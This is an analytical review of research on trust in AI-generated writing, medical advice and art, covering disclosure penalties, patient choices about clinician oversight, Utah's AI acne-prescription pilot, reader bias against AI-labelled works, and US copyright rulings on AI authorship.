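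That figure applies when the writer gives the AI little direction, puts in little effort and could not have produced the text alone. When the writer had steered the AI closely towards her own plan, readers thought disclosure less necessary, while writers, if anything, thought it slightly more necessary. Fang and colleagues' model therefore predicts almost no gap between the two groups when the writer is firmly in charge. The gap is widest when the AI takes the lead, which is also when readers most want disclosure.

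Neither the writer's effort nor the text's purpose (evaluation, learning or entertainment) significantly changed the answers. Fang and colleagues suggest that writers take too much credit for good results. They cite Fiona Draxler and colleagues, who found that writers were less likely to acknowledge help from AI than the same kind of help from a person. Others have described students who change the tone of AI text so that teachers will not recognise it.

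Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that concealment is common. Schilke and Reimann cite a 2023 poll by Fishbowl, a social network for professionals, in which 70% of workers who used ChatGPT at work had not told their boss. Dibia describes a 2026 study in which Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues ran detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels. None of the novels with a substantial amount of detected AI text disclosed it, and they took top sales positions from novels with no detected AI text.

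Some of the novelists may not have been hiding anything. Amazon asks self-publishing authors to report AI-generated content to the company, but when Dibia wrote, it did not show these reports to shoppers. An author could comply without penalty because readers would not find out. The detection figures also miss well-disguised AI text, so they do not measure the true rate of undisclosed use.

### Whether the penalty will fade

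Schilke and Reimann's theory gives a reason to expect that the penalty will shrink. If people doubt someone's effort and sincerity only when they notice an unusual practice, they may stop doubting once the practice is routine. Few people now think less of a colleague for using a spellchecker. Differences between individuals offer some support for this prediction. The penalty was smaller, though still present, among participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate, and Nakano and colleagues found that people who understood AI better were more tolerant of it.

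However, Schilke and Reimann write in *I Use AI at Work*, an article for the Mexican business school EGADE, that neither familiarity with AI nor frequent use of it reduced the trust penalty. They describe a kind of hypocrisy in which people criticise others for using AI when they use it themselves. The penalty may last longer for some kinds of writing than others. A routine report drafted by AI may soon seem normal, while a friend in hospital might still mind receiving a generated letter even if everybody sends them.

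A smaller penalty for disclosure would affect whether people disclose, as well as how readers feel. Suppose that the penalty for exposure, x, equals the disclosure penalty d plus an amount c for having hidden the AI use, so that x = d + c. Concealment then has the smaller expected penalty when the risk of exposure, r, is below d/(d + c). If d is 20 and c is 10, the threshold is two-thirds, as it was for the designer. If d falls to 5 while c stays at 10, the threshold drops to one-third, and if d falls to zero, concealment has no advantage. Making AI use normal could therefore do more for honesty than an unenforced fine, provided that people continue to resent concealment.

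Joos and colleagues' study, published in November 2026, measured trust in AI-rewritten posts without disclosing the AI use, so it doesn't show whether the penalty for disclosure has gone. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 3, rewrote six LinkedIn posts from before 2020 in several ways. The 214 participants saw a mixture of originals and rewritten posts, without labels or authors' names. Trustworthiness ratings for the two kinds differed by 0.016 on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.093 to +0.125.

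But nobody in the study disclosed anything, so it could not measure a disclosure penalty. It shows that the rewriting itself did not put readers off. When Joos and colleagues later asked who had written each post, participants were right in 49.1% of 856 judgements, wrong in 37.7% and undecided in the rest. They recognised only 43.0% of the rewritten posts and tended to assume a human author when unsure. Participants who said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI rated the rewritten ones lower, though this is only a correlation. For someone who wants to hide AI use, r is low as long as readers have only the text to judge by.

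One instruction told the models to add an idea that was not in the original post. Participants rated these posts as more trustworthy than posts the models had only refined, although the added idea came from no person's experience and nobody had checked it. On LinkedIn, such a post would appear with a real person's name and employer, and a colleague who asked about the new idea might find that this person had never thought about it.

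## Medical and other advice: performance, human oversight and liability

People act on advice, so bad advice can hurt them more than a poorly thought-out idea on LinkedIn, which usually does its readers little harm. A woman who follows bad advice about her insulin may end up in hospital, and she suffers the harm rather than whoever advised her.

Errors in advice are also harder to catch than errors in a newspaper, because usually only one person sees the advice, and she asked because she did not know the answer. If the advice injures her, she may need treatment and money to replace lost wages.

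Beger (2025), in *Not someone, but something*, an opinion paper on medical AI, describes seeing a doctor as a kind of delegation in which patients who are frightened or in pain hand over some control and the doctor takes on a professional duty in return. Handing control to an AI system is more like a bet, because the system cannot recognise that the patient is vulnerable. Beger thinks patients take comfort in knowing that someone will answer for a decision. After Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions, John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, similarly told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability".

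A doctor who oversees an AI system might help a patient by catching its mistakes, being accountable for them, or caring what happens to the patient. Most experiments on medical AI measure whether people want a doctor involved, but not why.

### What patients choose

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine visiting a clinic about a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth would photograph the rash, and an AI model would give an initial diagnosis. Each person saw six pairs of visits, chose one from each pair, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. Six features of the visits varied at random, including how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present, and who had approved the system. This design, called a conjoint experiment,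 can estimate how much each feature affects people's choices because the features vary independently.

The paper describes people as 18.4% more likely to choose a visit with a clinician, but the figure is a difference of 18.4 percentage points between two probabilities. Because people had to choose exactly half of the visits they saw, the chance of being chosen works out to about 59% for a visit with a clinician and 41% for one without.

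| Feature of the visit | Chance of choosing a visit without it | Chance with it | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as good as a general practitioner (GP) | 30.9% | 50.0% | 19.1 |
| AI as good as a specialist | 30.9% | 55.7% | 24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist | 30.9% | 63.4% | 32.5 |
| Clinician present | 40.8% | 59.2% | 18.4 |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator | 44.5% | 55.6% | 11.1 |
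| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a leading hospital group | 44.5% | 55.6% | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | 46.1% | 53.9% | 7.8 |

For the three rows on performance, "without it" means an AI that is worse than a GP.

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance matters most to patients, but this depends on which levels of performance are compared. The 32.5-point gap is between an AI that outperforms specialists and one that is worse than a GP, which few clinics would knowingly use. For a clinic that already has a GP-level system, moving to one that outperforms specialists adds only 13.4 points on average, less than having a clinician present does.

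The trust ratings followed almost the same pattern as the choices, except that GP-level performance raised trust more than a clinician's presence did, although the two had about the same effect on choice. When people explained their first choice, 25.7% mentioned the AI's performance and 22.7% mentioned the clinician.

Official approval also helped, but patients gave least weight to the local hospital's certificate. That is unfortunate, because medical AI can perform differently from one hospital to another, and only a local check can show how well it works on that hospital's patients. Participants preferred a system trained on data representative of the US population to one with no information about its training, by 11.9 points. They were no less willing to choose a system trained mainly on data from wealthy white men than one with no information. Perhaps they assumed the worst when they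 were told nothing, or did not see why the data mattered.

In real clinics, patients rarely learn any of this, and clinicians are often scarce. Nicholson Price, one of the researchers, warned in the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* that hospitals should not assume clinicians will have the time or skill to oversee AI at each visit. Rural patients who cannot easily see a doctor are among those medical AI could help most, but they are the least likely to get the doctor they want alongside it.

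### Adding AI to a doctor's advice

Every visit in the experiment involved AI, so it could not show whether people would prefer a doctor who does not use it. In a 2024 study in *Nature Medicine*, Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde showed people the same medical advice with a label attributing it to a doctor, an AI system, or a doctor working with AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, even if it also mentioned a doctor. In *Public perception of physicians who use artificial intelligence* (2025), the same researchers found that people saw doctors who advertised their use of AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic than doctors whose advertisements did not mention it.

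These results are compatible with the American conjoint experiment, because people may find a doctor who uses AI more attractive than AI alone but less attractive than a doctor alone. The advertisements and labels also gave no evidence of how well the AI worked, so people had to rely on their own opinion of medical AI, which is often low. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, a survey of more than 13,000 patients, 43.6% trusted AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis. Of the patients who described themselves as AI experts, 77.3% were confident that AI would improve health care, compared with 48.5% of all patients.

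*From Assistance to Autonomy*, a plan for a study of facial surgery, reviews earlier research and reports that patients are more comfortable with AI if a doctor supervises the final decision, and that acceptance rises when doctors endorse the system and explain it. A doctor who explains why she uses a system gives the patient a reason to think that it works, which a label reading "doctor and AI" does not.

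Labels have had a similar effect on legal advice. In *Objection Overruled!* (2025), Eike Schneiders and colleagues ran three experiments with 288 people, using legal advice written by either lawyers or a language model. People who did not know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice. When they knew the source, this preference disappeared, but they did not reject the model's advice. Altay and Gilardi's label similarly took away the advantage of ChatGPT's headlines.

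Neither result shows which advice was better, because lay people can judge whether a legal answer is clear and confident but seldom know whether it is right. Participants also had nothing at stake. A real client might prefer the lawyer's less fluent answer because she can sue a negligent lawyer, and a study that measures only willingness to act on a text cannot detect this preference.

### Whom people hold responsible

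*Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (Khullar et al., 2021) surveyed American doctors and members of the public on who should be liable when care involving AI goes wrong.

| Who should be liable | Public | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 66.0% | 57.3% |
| The company that sold the AI | 32.9% | 43.8% |
| The healthcare organisation | 22.6% | 29.2% |

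The percentages add up to more than 100, so some people wanted to hold more than one party liable. Most doctors accepted that doctors should be liable, but they were more likely than the public to hold the software company liable too. Self-interest may explain this, or doctors may know better than the public how little they can see of how the software works. The survey predates ChatGPT, and its respondents were thinking of care that a doctor delivers with an algorithm's help, so it does not show whom they would blame if no doctor were involved.

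People may also hold an AI adviser less responsible than a human one. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), participants made a decision that affected someone else's money. Some first read advice from a person or an AI system to act selfishly or generously, and others read none. Evaluators then judged how responsible each decision-maker and adviser was, and could give up some of their own money to punish the decision-maker. They held selfish people more responsible after AI advice than after human advice, so a human adviser took on more of the responsibility than an AI one. But they punished selfish people equally in both cases. They punished them less if they had followed selfish advice, and more if they had ignored generous advice, than if they had received none.

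This finding matters to doctors because people may excuse a doctor less for following an AI system's bad recommendation than for following a colleague's. It is weaker evidence about patients, because the selfish participants harmed somebody else, while a patient who follows bad advice harms herself and is more likely to receive sympathy than punishment.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied advisers whose mistakes are caught by an AI system. In a simulation, 157 people planned their university courses with an academic adviser. Some advisers worked alone, some asked an AI assistant to check the plan, and some had an assistant that monitored the conversation and flagged problems automatically. In half the versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, but the mistake was always corrected, so every student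 left with a valid plan.

Students still had less trust in an adviser who had made a mistake, and were less willing to use that adviser again. Catching the error did not increase trust in the AI assistant. The loss of trust in the adviser looked smallest when the AI monitored the conversation automatically, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only about 26 people in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

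Kim and colleagues conclude that people hold the human they deal with responsible, even when AI visibly shapes the outcome. If so, when an adviser runs an AI check in front of a client, the client sees her mistakes and gives her no credit for catching them. An adviser who cares about her reputation would be better off running the check before the client arrives. The client would get the same correct plan but learn less about how often the adviser is wrong.

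### Utah's acne prescriptions

In these studies a human adviser is either present or absent, whereas a pilot in Utah removes the human gradually. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI system to issue initial prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), adults download an app, verify their identity, give consent, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes they receive a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription. The service starts at $4.99 a month. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reported that the system was already prescribing for some patients.

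| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Who can explain a particular prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it | The physicians who approved it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | The reviewing physician, who did not make the decision |
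| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | The company, unless a physician has reviewed the case |

Suppose the system prescribes a cream to a patient with eczema, and it inflames her face. In the first stage, two licensed physicians would have decided that the cream was right for her. She could ask them for their reasons and expect them to answer for the decision as they would for any other prescription. In the second stage, up to a week might pass before a physician saw the case. That physician could tell her whether the prescription was sensible, but would be assessing a decision that no person had made. In the third stage, a physician would review her case because of the side effect, but only after it had harmed her. If the cream had merely failed to work and she had not asked for a review, there would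 be a 90% chance that no physician ever looked at her case.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), between the state and the company, makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. Nolla's terms of service may not exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the system's outputs cause. The agreement also requires Nolla to have the financial resources to run the system responsibly, which matters because patients who sue can recover only what the company is able to pay.

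The protection has limits. The agreement stops Nolla from disclaiming liability but does not concede that Nolla is liable, so an injured patient still has to prove her case. It preserves remedies for people the system physically harms, under laws the state has not waived for the pilot. It also preserves the right of public bodies to seek remedies, except for Utah's Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the licensing laws. A patient might therefore be able to sue over a prescription that the division could not act on. The state must approve each move to a new stage in writing, but the agreement specifies that it does not endorse the technology.

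Critics had already raised the issue of licences over an earlier Utah pilot, in which the start-up Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement late. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In May Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the board's call to suspend the pilot. It argued that clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability, and that no software holds a medical licence. Nolla's agreement meets the objection about liability. But a company has no medical licence to lose, and the threat of losing one is among the main reasons patients have to expect that a doctor they have never met will be careful.

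Doctronic's pilot also has a phased design. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and then about 10% at random. But a renewal continues a treatment that a licensed professional has already chosen, whereas in Nolla's third stage most patients will have a prescription that no person has considered.

### Whether the safeguards would catch a fault

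To move to the next stage, Nolla has to reach 95% agreement with the physicians and have no serious adverse events. Meeting the second target is weak evidence of safety with so few patients. If the true rate of serious reactions were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients. Even 500 patients without a serious reaction cannot rule out a rate of about 0.6%. Acne creams also seldom cause serious harm, so a system that often chose the wrong cream could meet the second target.

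The agreement target is a better measure of the prescriptions' quality, but its value depends on how the physicians reach their view. Two physicians who work independently of each other can still both start from the AI's suggestion. In Liu and Wu's trial, by contrast, physicians recorded their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. If Nolla's physicians see the prescription first, some of the 95% agreement may be deference to the AI.

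The target also assumes that the physicians are right. Medical Economics describes an August 2026 essay in JAMA, a leading medical journal, which argues that AI may soon give better care than doctors in some parts of medicine, and that doctors who oversee it could make the results worse. The essay reports that where AI alone consistently does better than humans alone, it also tends to do better than the two together. A system that disagreed with its physicians in one case in ten, and was right every time, would fail Nolla's test. Following patients to see whose choice of treatment worked would be a fairer test than counting agreements.

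Once the third stage begins, reviewers will probably find a common fault but may take a while to notice a rare one. Suppose Nolla treats 1,000 patients a month and a fault gives five of them the wrong cream. Each of the five has a 90% chance of being left out of the 10% sample, so the chance that reviewers see none of them in a month is 0.9^5, or 59%. After six months the chance that they have seen none is only 4%, but by then 30 people have had the wrong cream. These figures assume that reviewers recognise the mistake when they see it. Side-effect reports would shorten the delay for creams that cause a reaction, but not for those that do nothing.

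### A check, someone to blame, or someone who cares

Nolla treats the physicians as a check on the AI that it can mostly withdraw once the AI agrees with them. Patients may want a doctor for other reasons. If they want one only to catch errors, a doctor's presence should matter less to them as the AI improves, and should hardly matter when it outperforms specialists. Bracic and colleagues varied performance and the clinician's presence independently, so their 36,000 observations could show whether this happens, but the published results give only the average effect of each. The descriptions also didn't explain what the clinician would do, so some participants may have imagined a second opinion and others a comforting presence.

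There is good indirect evidence that patients want a check on the system. FDA approval and a Mayo Clinic certificate each raised the chance of choosing a visit by 11.1 percentage points, though neither gives the patient someone who knows her or would comfort her. Both are mainly evidence that the system works, and people who explained their choices mentioned performance more often than anything else.

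The evidence that patients want someone to blame is much weaker. Khullar and colleagues found that most people would hold the doctor liable after an error, but that does not show that people would choose a doctor so that they can hold someone liable. A study could test this by offering people visits without a clinician, with some clinics promising an explanation and compensation if the diagnosis is wrong and others promising nothing. If the promise made up for much of the 18.4 points, accountability would explain part of the clinician's appeal. None of these studies offered participants such a promise.

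Reis and colleagues came closest to measuring whether patients miss being cared for, because they asked about empathy and reliability separately. People rated the same advice lower on both when its label mentioned AI, so they seem to value something in a human adviser besides accuracy. It is still unclear whether a perceived lack of empathy or doubts about reliability would put a patient off. Someone waiting for a cancer diagnosis probably wants empathy, but a person who sends a photograph of her acne to an app may not.

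According to ABC News, Nolla's patients can ask a doctor questions in the app at any time at no extra cost. Their questions may be more informative than a survey. Some will ask whether the cream is right for them, and others whether the redness will fade or who will pay for the damage. The agreement allows Nolla to share data for evaluation with the state and, with identities removed, with outside auditors, so Utah could ask for a count of each kind of question before it lets the physicians reduce their oversight.

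## Art and literature: what audiences want from an author

Poems and paintings seldom injure anyone, so audiences have less need for an author who can explain what went wrong or pay for the damage than they do in medicine. They may still want an author because they care whether somebody made the choices, took trouble over them and meant something. Experiments that show people the same work under different labels help to separate these two reasons for wanting an author.

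### The same work under two labels

Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, asked 149 people to rate 30 paintings, all made by an AI program. Each painting carried a label, picked at random for each viewer, that attributed it to a human or to an AI, so the paintings themselves could not explain any difference in ratings between the two labels.

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans did much the same with poems and short fiction in 16 experiments with 27,000 participants. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that learning of AI involvement lowered readers' ratings by 6.2% on average. In one experiment, described in their *Online Appendix*, 2,753 people read a short story by GPT-4. The researchers told some of them that ChatGPT had written it and others that "a participant in a prior study" had.

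| Judgement | Fall for paintings labelled as AI work (standard deviations) | Fall for stories labelled as AI work (points on the rating scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Liking or enjoyment | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Beauty (paintings), quality (stories) | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Profundity | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Worth | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Authenticity | Not asked | 0.44 |
| Effort | Not asked | 1.23 |

The columns use different units, and the story figures are for versions told in the third person, so only the order within each column means much. In both columns, the label had little effect on how much people liked the work and a larger effect on what they believed about its depth or how it was made.

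De Rooij's *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025) pooled the research on images and found a similar pattern. The average fall in ratings was small for perception and for emotion and value, and moderate for meaning. In the first experiment of *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, the AI label had its largest effects on how expensive and skilful the images seemed. In an earlier experiment by Martin Ragot and colleagues, summarised by Dibia, 565 participants rated identical paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when a label attributed them to AI.

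The size of the effect varies a good deal. De Rooij found that it depended on the audience's age and the style of the art, and told PsyPost, in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, that it seemed particularly strong in online studies, so gallery visitors may react differently. What people do may also differ from how they rate a work. In one of the fiction experiments, readers could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece, and the AI label made no significant difference to how many did. But when the label gave no further description of the AI, it didn't clearly reduce the story's appeal either, so the experiment may have been a weak test.

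These results are poor evidence that audiences want an accountable author. In most of the experiments, the human author was unnamed and could not be contacted. Readers were told only that the work was "human-created" or that a participant in an earlier study had made it. People still preferred the work with that label. Their preference seems to concern where the work came from, which giving them a way to complain would not change.

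Readers may rate stories lower when they think AI wrote them because they assume less effort went into them. When Raj, Berg and Seamans compared readers who thought equal effort had gone into a story, those who believed ChatGPT had written it rated it 0.23 to 0.36 points higher on creativity, quality and enjoyment than the others did. But readers may also infer effort from a story they enjoyed, so the comparison cannot show that effort caused the enjoyment. Bellaiche and colleagues cite an experiment by Rebecca Chamberlain and colleagues in which people judged AI art less harshly after watching videos of robots physically producing it. Raj, Berg and Seamans favour authenticity as the explanation, because it accounted for the AI penalty in every experiment that measured authenticity.

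Most of these designs also cannot distinguish a penalty for AI from a bonus for humans. An experiment on advertisements and campaign messages could, because some participants saw no label. Ten professional writers at a consulting firm and GPT-4 produced the texts, alone or with each other's drafts, and about 1,200 people rated them. Without labels, people preferred the texts for which GPT-4 produced the final version. Labels raised the ratings of purely human texts and did not significantly change the rest. People therefore favoured human work without showing an aversion to AI, at least in advertising, where few readers look for self-expression.

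### Works that people cannot tell apart

Most people cannot act on a preference for human work unless it is labeled. In a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, participants asked whether a poem was by a person or ChatGPT were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. According to Dibia, they also rated the AI poems higher on rhythm and beauty. *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias toward AI-generated* art reports a similar result for images. Its participants could not reliably tell AI images from human ones and liked the AI images more.

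Porter and Machery, whose participants were not experts, suggest that ChatGPT's poems were simpler and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. In his reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis rejects the idea that such ratings reflect well on the AI poems. They disagree over whose taste should count. A poem that pleases most people on one reading may bore someone who reads poetry every week, and the experiments did not test whether anyone wanted to read the AI poems twice.

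Sales give a better idea of what people will pay for. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) scanned self-published genre novels for AI text and matched them to Amazon sales records. Books in which their software flagged more than a quarter of the text made up 20% of the titles and 12.1% of early sales. Books with no detected AI text made up 62.9% of the titles and 71.7% of early sales. The average AI-heavy title sold about half as many early copies as the average title with no detected AI text. The books carried no AI labels, so labels cannot explain the gap, but weaker writing or less marketing might.

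The AI-heavy books' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026, and the most successful one earned $643,000 from 80,431 sales. Many readers evidently buy such novels when nobody tells them how the author made them, though they might have refused if they had known. Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an independent analysis found that it was largely AI-generated, which suggests that at least one large publisher expected its readers to mind.

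Readers of genre fiction were also used to authors they could not identify. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a producer known as "Coral Hart", who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies. They speculate that a prolific pen name can become a brand, as happens with established novelists who employ ghostwriters. Such a brand helps readers guess whether they will enjoy the next book, but gives them no reason to think a person wrote it.

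### Art as achievement

The philosopher Denis Dutton gave the best-known argument that a work's origin is part of what audiences rightly value. In *Artistic Crimes* (1979), his essay on forgery, he argued that every work of art is a kind of performance in which a person overcomes certain difficulties. A listener may admire a pianist's speed on a recording, then learn that an engineer sped up the tape. The recording sounds the same, but the pianist never played that fast. A forged painting similarly misrepresents what its maker achieved.

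Alfred Lessing had taken nearly the opposite view in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965). He argued that a forgery lacks originality, which matters to the history of art, but can be as beautiful as a genuine painting. The label experiments partly support both philosophers. Learning a work's origin changes people's judgements of beauty and liking only a little, as Lessing would expect, but it has a larger effect on their judgements of depth, skill and effort, which concern the artist's performance.

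Dutton's argument explains why an unlabelled AI novel can seem like a cheat even to a reader who enjoyed it, but it does not imply that the novel is bad. People admire sunsets even though they are nobody's achievement, and a listener may enjoy the sped-up recording as a strange new sound once she knows what it is.

In 2021, John Danaher and Sven Nyholm described "achievement gaps" at work, in which automation produces something valuable but leaves people with little to take credit for. These are the positive counterpart of responsibility gaps. FAU's *Beyond Responsibility*, the programme of a 2026 workshop in Germany, lists several responses. Daniel Tigard, who doubts that AI creates new responsibility gaps, also denies that automation creates achievement gaps. P. H. Kieval allows that AI systems can have achievements of their own, and Daniela Vacek answers that people can share an achievement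 collectively or hold it vicariously.

Vacek's proposal works better for a research team than for a poem. Building a language model is difficult, and a reader could admire the engineers who did it. But none of them decided how a particular sonnet should end, so it would be a mistake to admire them for its last line.

In 2024 Tamer Nawar argued that pictures people make by typing prompts are not works of authorship. He attributed this "authorship gap" to the systems' limited ability to represent the grammar and composition of an instruction, rather than to their randomness or the small amount of labour involved. On that view the gap could shrink as models follow instructions more exactly. Dutton's argument suggests the opposite, since a system that carries out a vague wish perfectly leaves its user with less to achieve.

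### Directing, choosing and revising

Many people who make art with AI reply that they are its authors, because directing, selecting and editing an AI system's output is creative work. They point out that a film director does not have to act, hold the camera or sew the costumes, and that a photographer relies on a machine to form the image.

How good this reply is depends on how much a person directs, selects and edits. Suppose a writer wants a short story about a lighthouse keeper who falsifies his logbook.

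| Workflow | What the writer does | What she can explain to a reader | Likely US copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Types a sentence and publishes the first result | The premise | None in the model's text |
| Best of 200 | Generates 200 versions, reads them all and publishes one unchanged | The premise, and why she preferred this version | None in the model's text |
| Hundreds of revisions | Spends four months replacing the ending, rewriting dialogue and rejecting alternatives | Nearly every passage | Her own passages, and her selection and arrangement |

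In his abstract for the workshop, Nyholm ties authorship to three ideas: authors are accountable for their texts, writing is a form of agency, and authors deserve credit for good work. The writer's agency and the credit she deserves differ greatly across the three workflows, but she is equally accountable in all of them because she published the story. If it defames a real lighthouse keeper, she cannot excuse herself by saying that she typed only one sentence.

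Suppose a reader of an AI-generated story asks why the keeper's daughter never speaks. A writer who used one prompt can only guess, as the reader can. A writer who chose the story from 200 versions might say that the daughter's silence drew her to this one. That is a real reason for choosing the story, but it doesn't explain why the daughter is silent. Her choice also determines very little of the text, since eight yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one version in 200. A street photographer also picks one frame out of hundreds, but she chose where to stand and when to press the shutter for each of them.

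The writer who revised for four months tried giving the daughter lines and cut them, so she can answer for the daughter's silence even if it was in the model's first draft. The reply succeeds in her case. Some of the sentences are still not hers, but that is true of much admired writing. The editor Gordon Lish cut some of Raymond Carver's stories by more than half, and readers still call Carver their author. But Lish could claim a share of the credit, and has, while the model's share belongs to nobody.

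Fiction readers do not yet distinguish between a story written by AI and one written by a person using AI. Raj, Berg and Seamans showed 1,572 people prize-winning short stories by human writers. The stories' appeal fell by 0.393 points when readers thought that an AI model had written them and by 0.390 when they thought that a person had done so "using an AI model". For news, by contrast, Altay and Gilardi found that the AI label had no detectable effect once readers learned that a journalist had written the article. This may be because a journalist's involvement suggests that someone checked the facts, and a short story has few facts to check.

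But the words "using an AI model" cover all three workflows, and readers may have pictured a single prompt. Researchers could test this better by telling some readers that the story took four months of revision with AI and others that it took one prompt, then asking both groups about effort, authenticity and enjoyment. If both groups gave similar ratings, readers would be objecting to AI itself. If readers rated the revised story higher, a novelist could recover some of her credit by publishing her drafts.

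### Copyright as a rule about credit

Similar cases have been decided under American copyright law, although the legal question is narrower. Copyright gives authors control over copying, and with it the chance to earn money from their work. It doesn't determine who is accountable for the work's contents. A publisher can be liable for a defamatory picture even if nobody owns its copyright.

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming a machine he had built as its author. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. The court held that a human being must be the author in the first instance. It based much of its reasoning on the wording of the Copyright Act, which measures the length of protection by the author's lifetime and passes rights to the author's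 heirs. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

The ruling did not decide how much a person must contribute when working with AI. Thaler had listed the machine as the only author, and the court refused to consider his later argument that he was the author because he had made and used it.

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone, with the technology then available, do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. Revising a prompt many times does not change this, because each attempt generates another output without giving the user more control. People can hold copyright in their own writing or drawing that remains perceptible in the result, in their creative changes to AI output, and in their creative selection and arrangement of AI material.

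Three decisions by the U.S. Copyright Office show how it treats work made with AI. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, it protected Kristina Kashtanova's text and her arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual pictures, which she had generated with Midjourney. It refused to register Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, because Allen would not exclude the AI-generated parts from his claim. He said he had used at least 624 prompts, and he has challenged the refusal in court. In 2025 the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image whose maker had selected regions and regenerated them one after another. The registration covers how he selected and arranged the AI material.

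Allen probably worked harder than many photographers who own the copyright in their snapshots, but the US Supreme Court held in a 1991 case about a telephone directory that copyright rewards originality, not labour. Audiences in the label experiments care a great deal about effort, so the public could reasonably disagree with the law about whether Allen is an author. The Office's test also resembles the question about the daughter's silence, because both depend on whether a person decided on a particular feature of the work.

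### Where somebody has to answer

In his 1969 lecture *What Is an Author?*, the philosopher Michel Foucault argued that texts began to have authors in the modern sense partly because authorities wanted someone to punish for them. In his account, people had long circulated stories and epics without asking who composed them. Names became important once writing could be an offence, and rules about literary property came later. This cannot be the whole history, since ancient poets also sought fame under their own names, but it helps explain why we use the word "author" both for the person authorities blame for a text and for the person audiences admire for it.

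For most poems and paintings, only the second role matters much. European disclosure law partly reflects this by allowing less obtrusive labels on evidently artistic works. Accountability matters in art mainly when a work harms someone or makes a claim about the real world.

Imitation can harm living artists. American copyright protects particular works, not general styles, so an illustrator may have no legal claim when strangers generate pictures that look like hers. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, argues that human artists are nevertheless responsible for how they use one another's work. People can blame a plagiarist, praise James Joyce for what he made of Homer in *Ulysses*, or ask either for reasons, but they cannot do this with an AI model. Bozenhard uses this difference to justify letting artists restrict AI training without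 restricting what people may learn from them.

The argument is incomplete because people are involved in the imitation too. Somebody typed the illustrator's name into the prompt, and somebody at the company chose the training data. Bozenhard replies that responsibility may then be spread too widely to be useful. That is a fair worry about the users. If 10,000 people each generate one picture in her style, the illustrator may lose her commissions even though no single user did her much harm. The worry applies less to the company, which could refuse prompts that name living artists or pay the artists it imitates, so in this case she needs an accountable organisation more than an author.

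A novel about addiction can be good whoever wrote it, but a memoirist claims that the events in the book happened to the person named on the cover. In 2006 the website The Smoking Gun revealed that James Frey had invented or exaggerated parts of his memoir *A Million Little Pieces*. He described spending 87 days in jail, but he had spent only a few hours in custody. His publisher, Random House, agreed to refund readers who stated that they had bought the book believing it was true.

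A memoir written with AI can still be true. A woman who talks to a model for 30 hours about her childhood and corrects its draft can vouch for the result, as people have long vouched for memoirs by ghostwriters. But if a producer generates the childhood as well and publishes the book under an invented name, it describes nobody's life, even if every event is plausible and readers rate it highly. A reader who wanted her money back would first have to identify the producer, whom the shop knows because it pays the royalties.

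## Disclosure law: when a responsible publisher replaces the AI label

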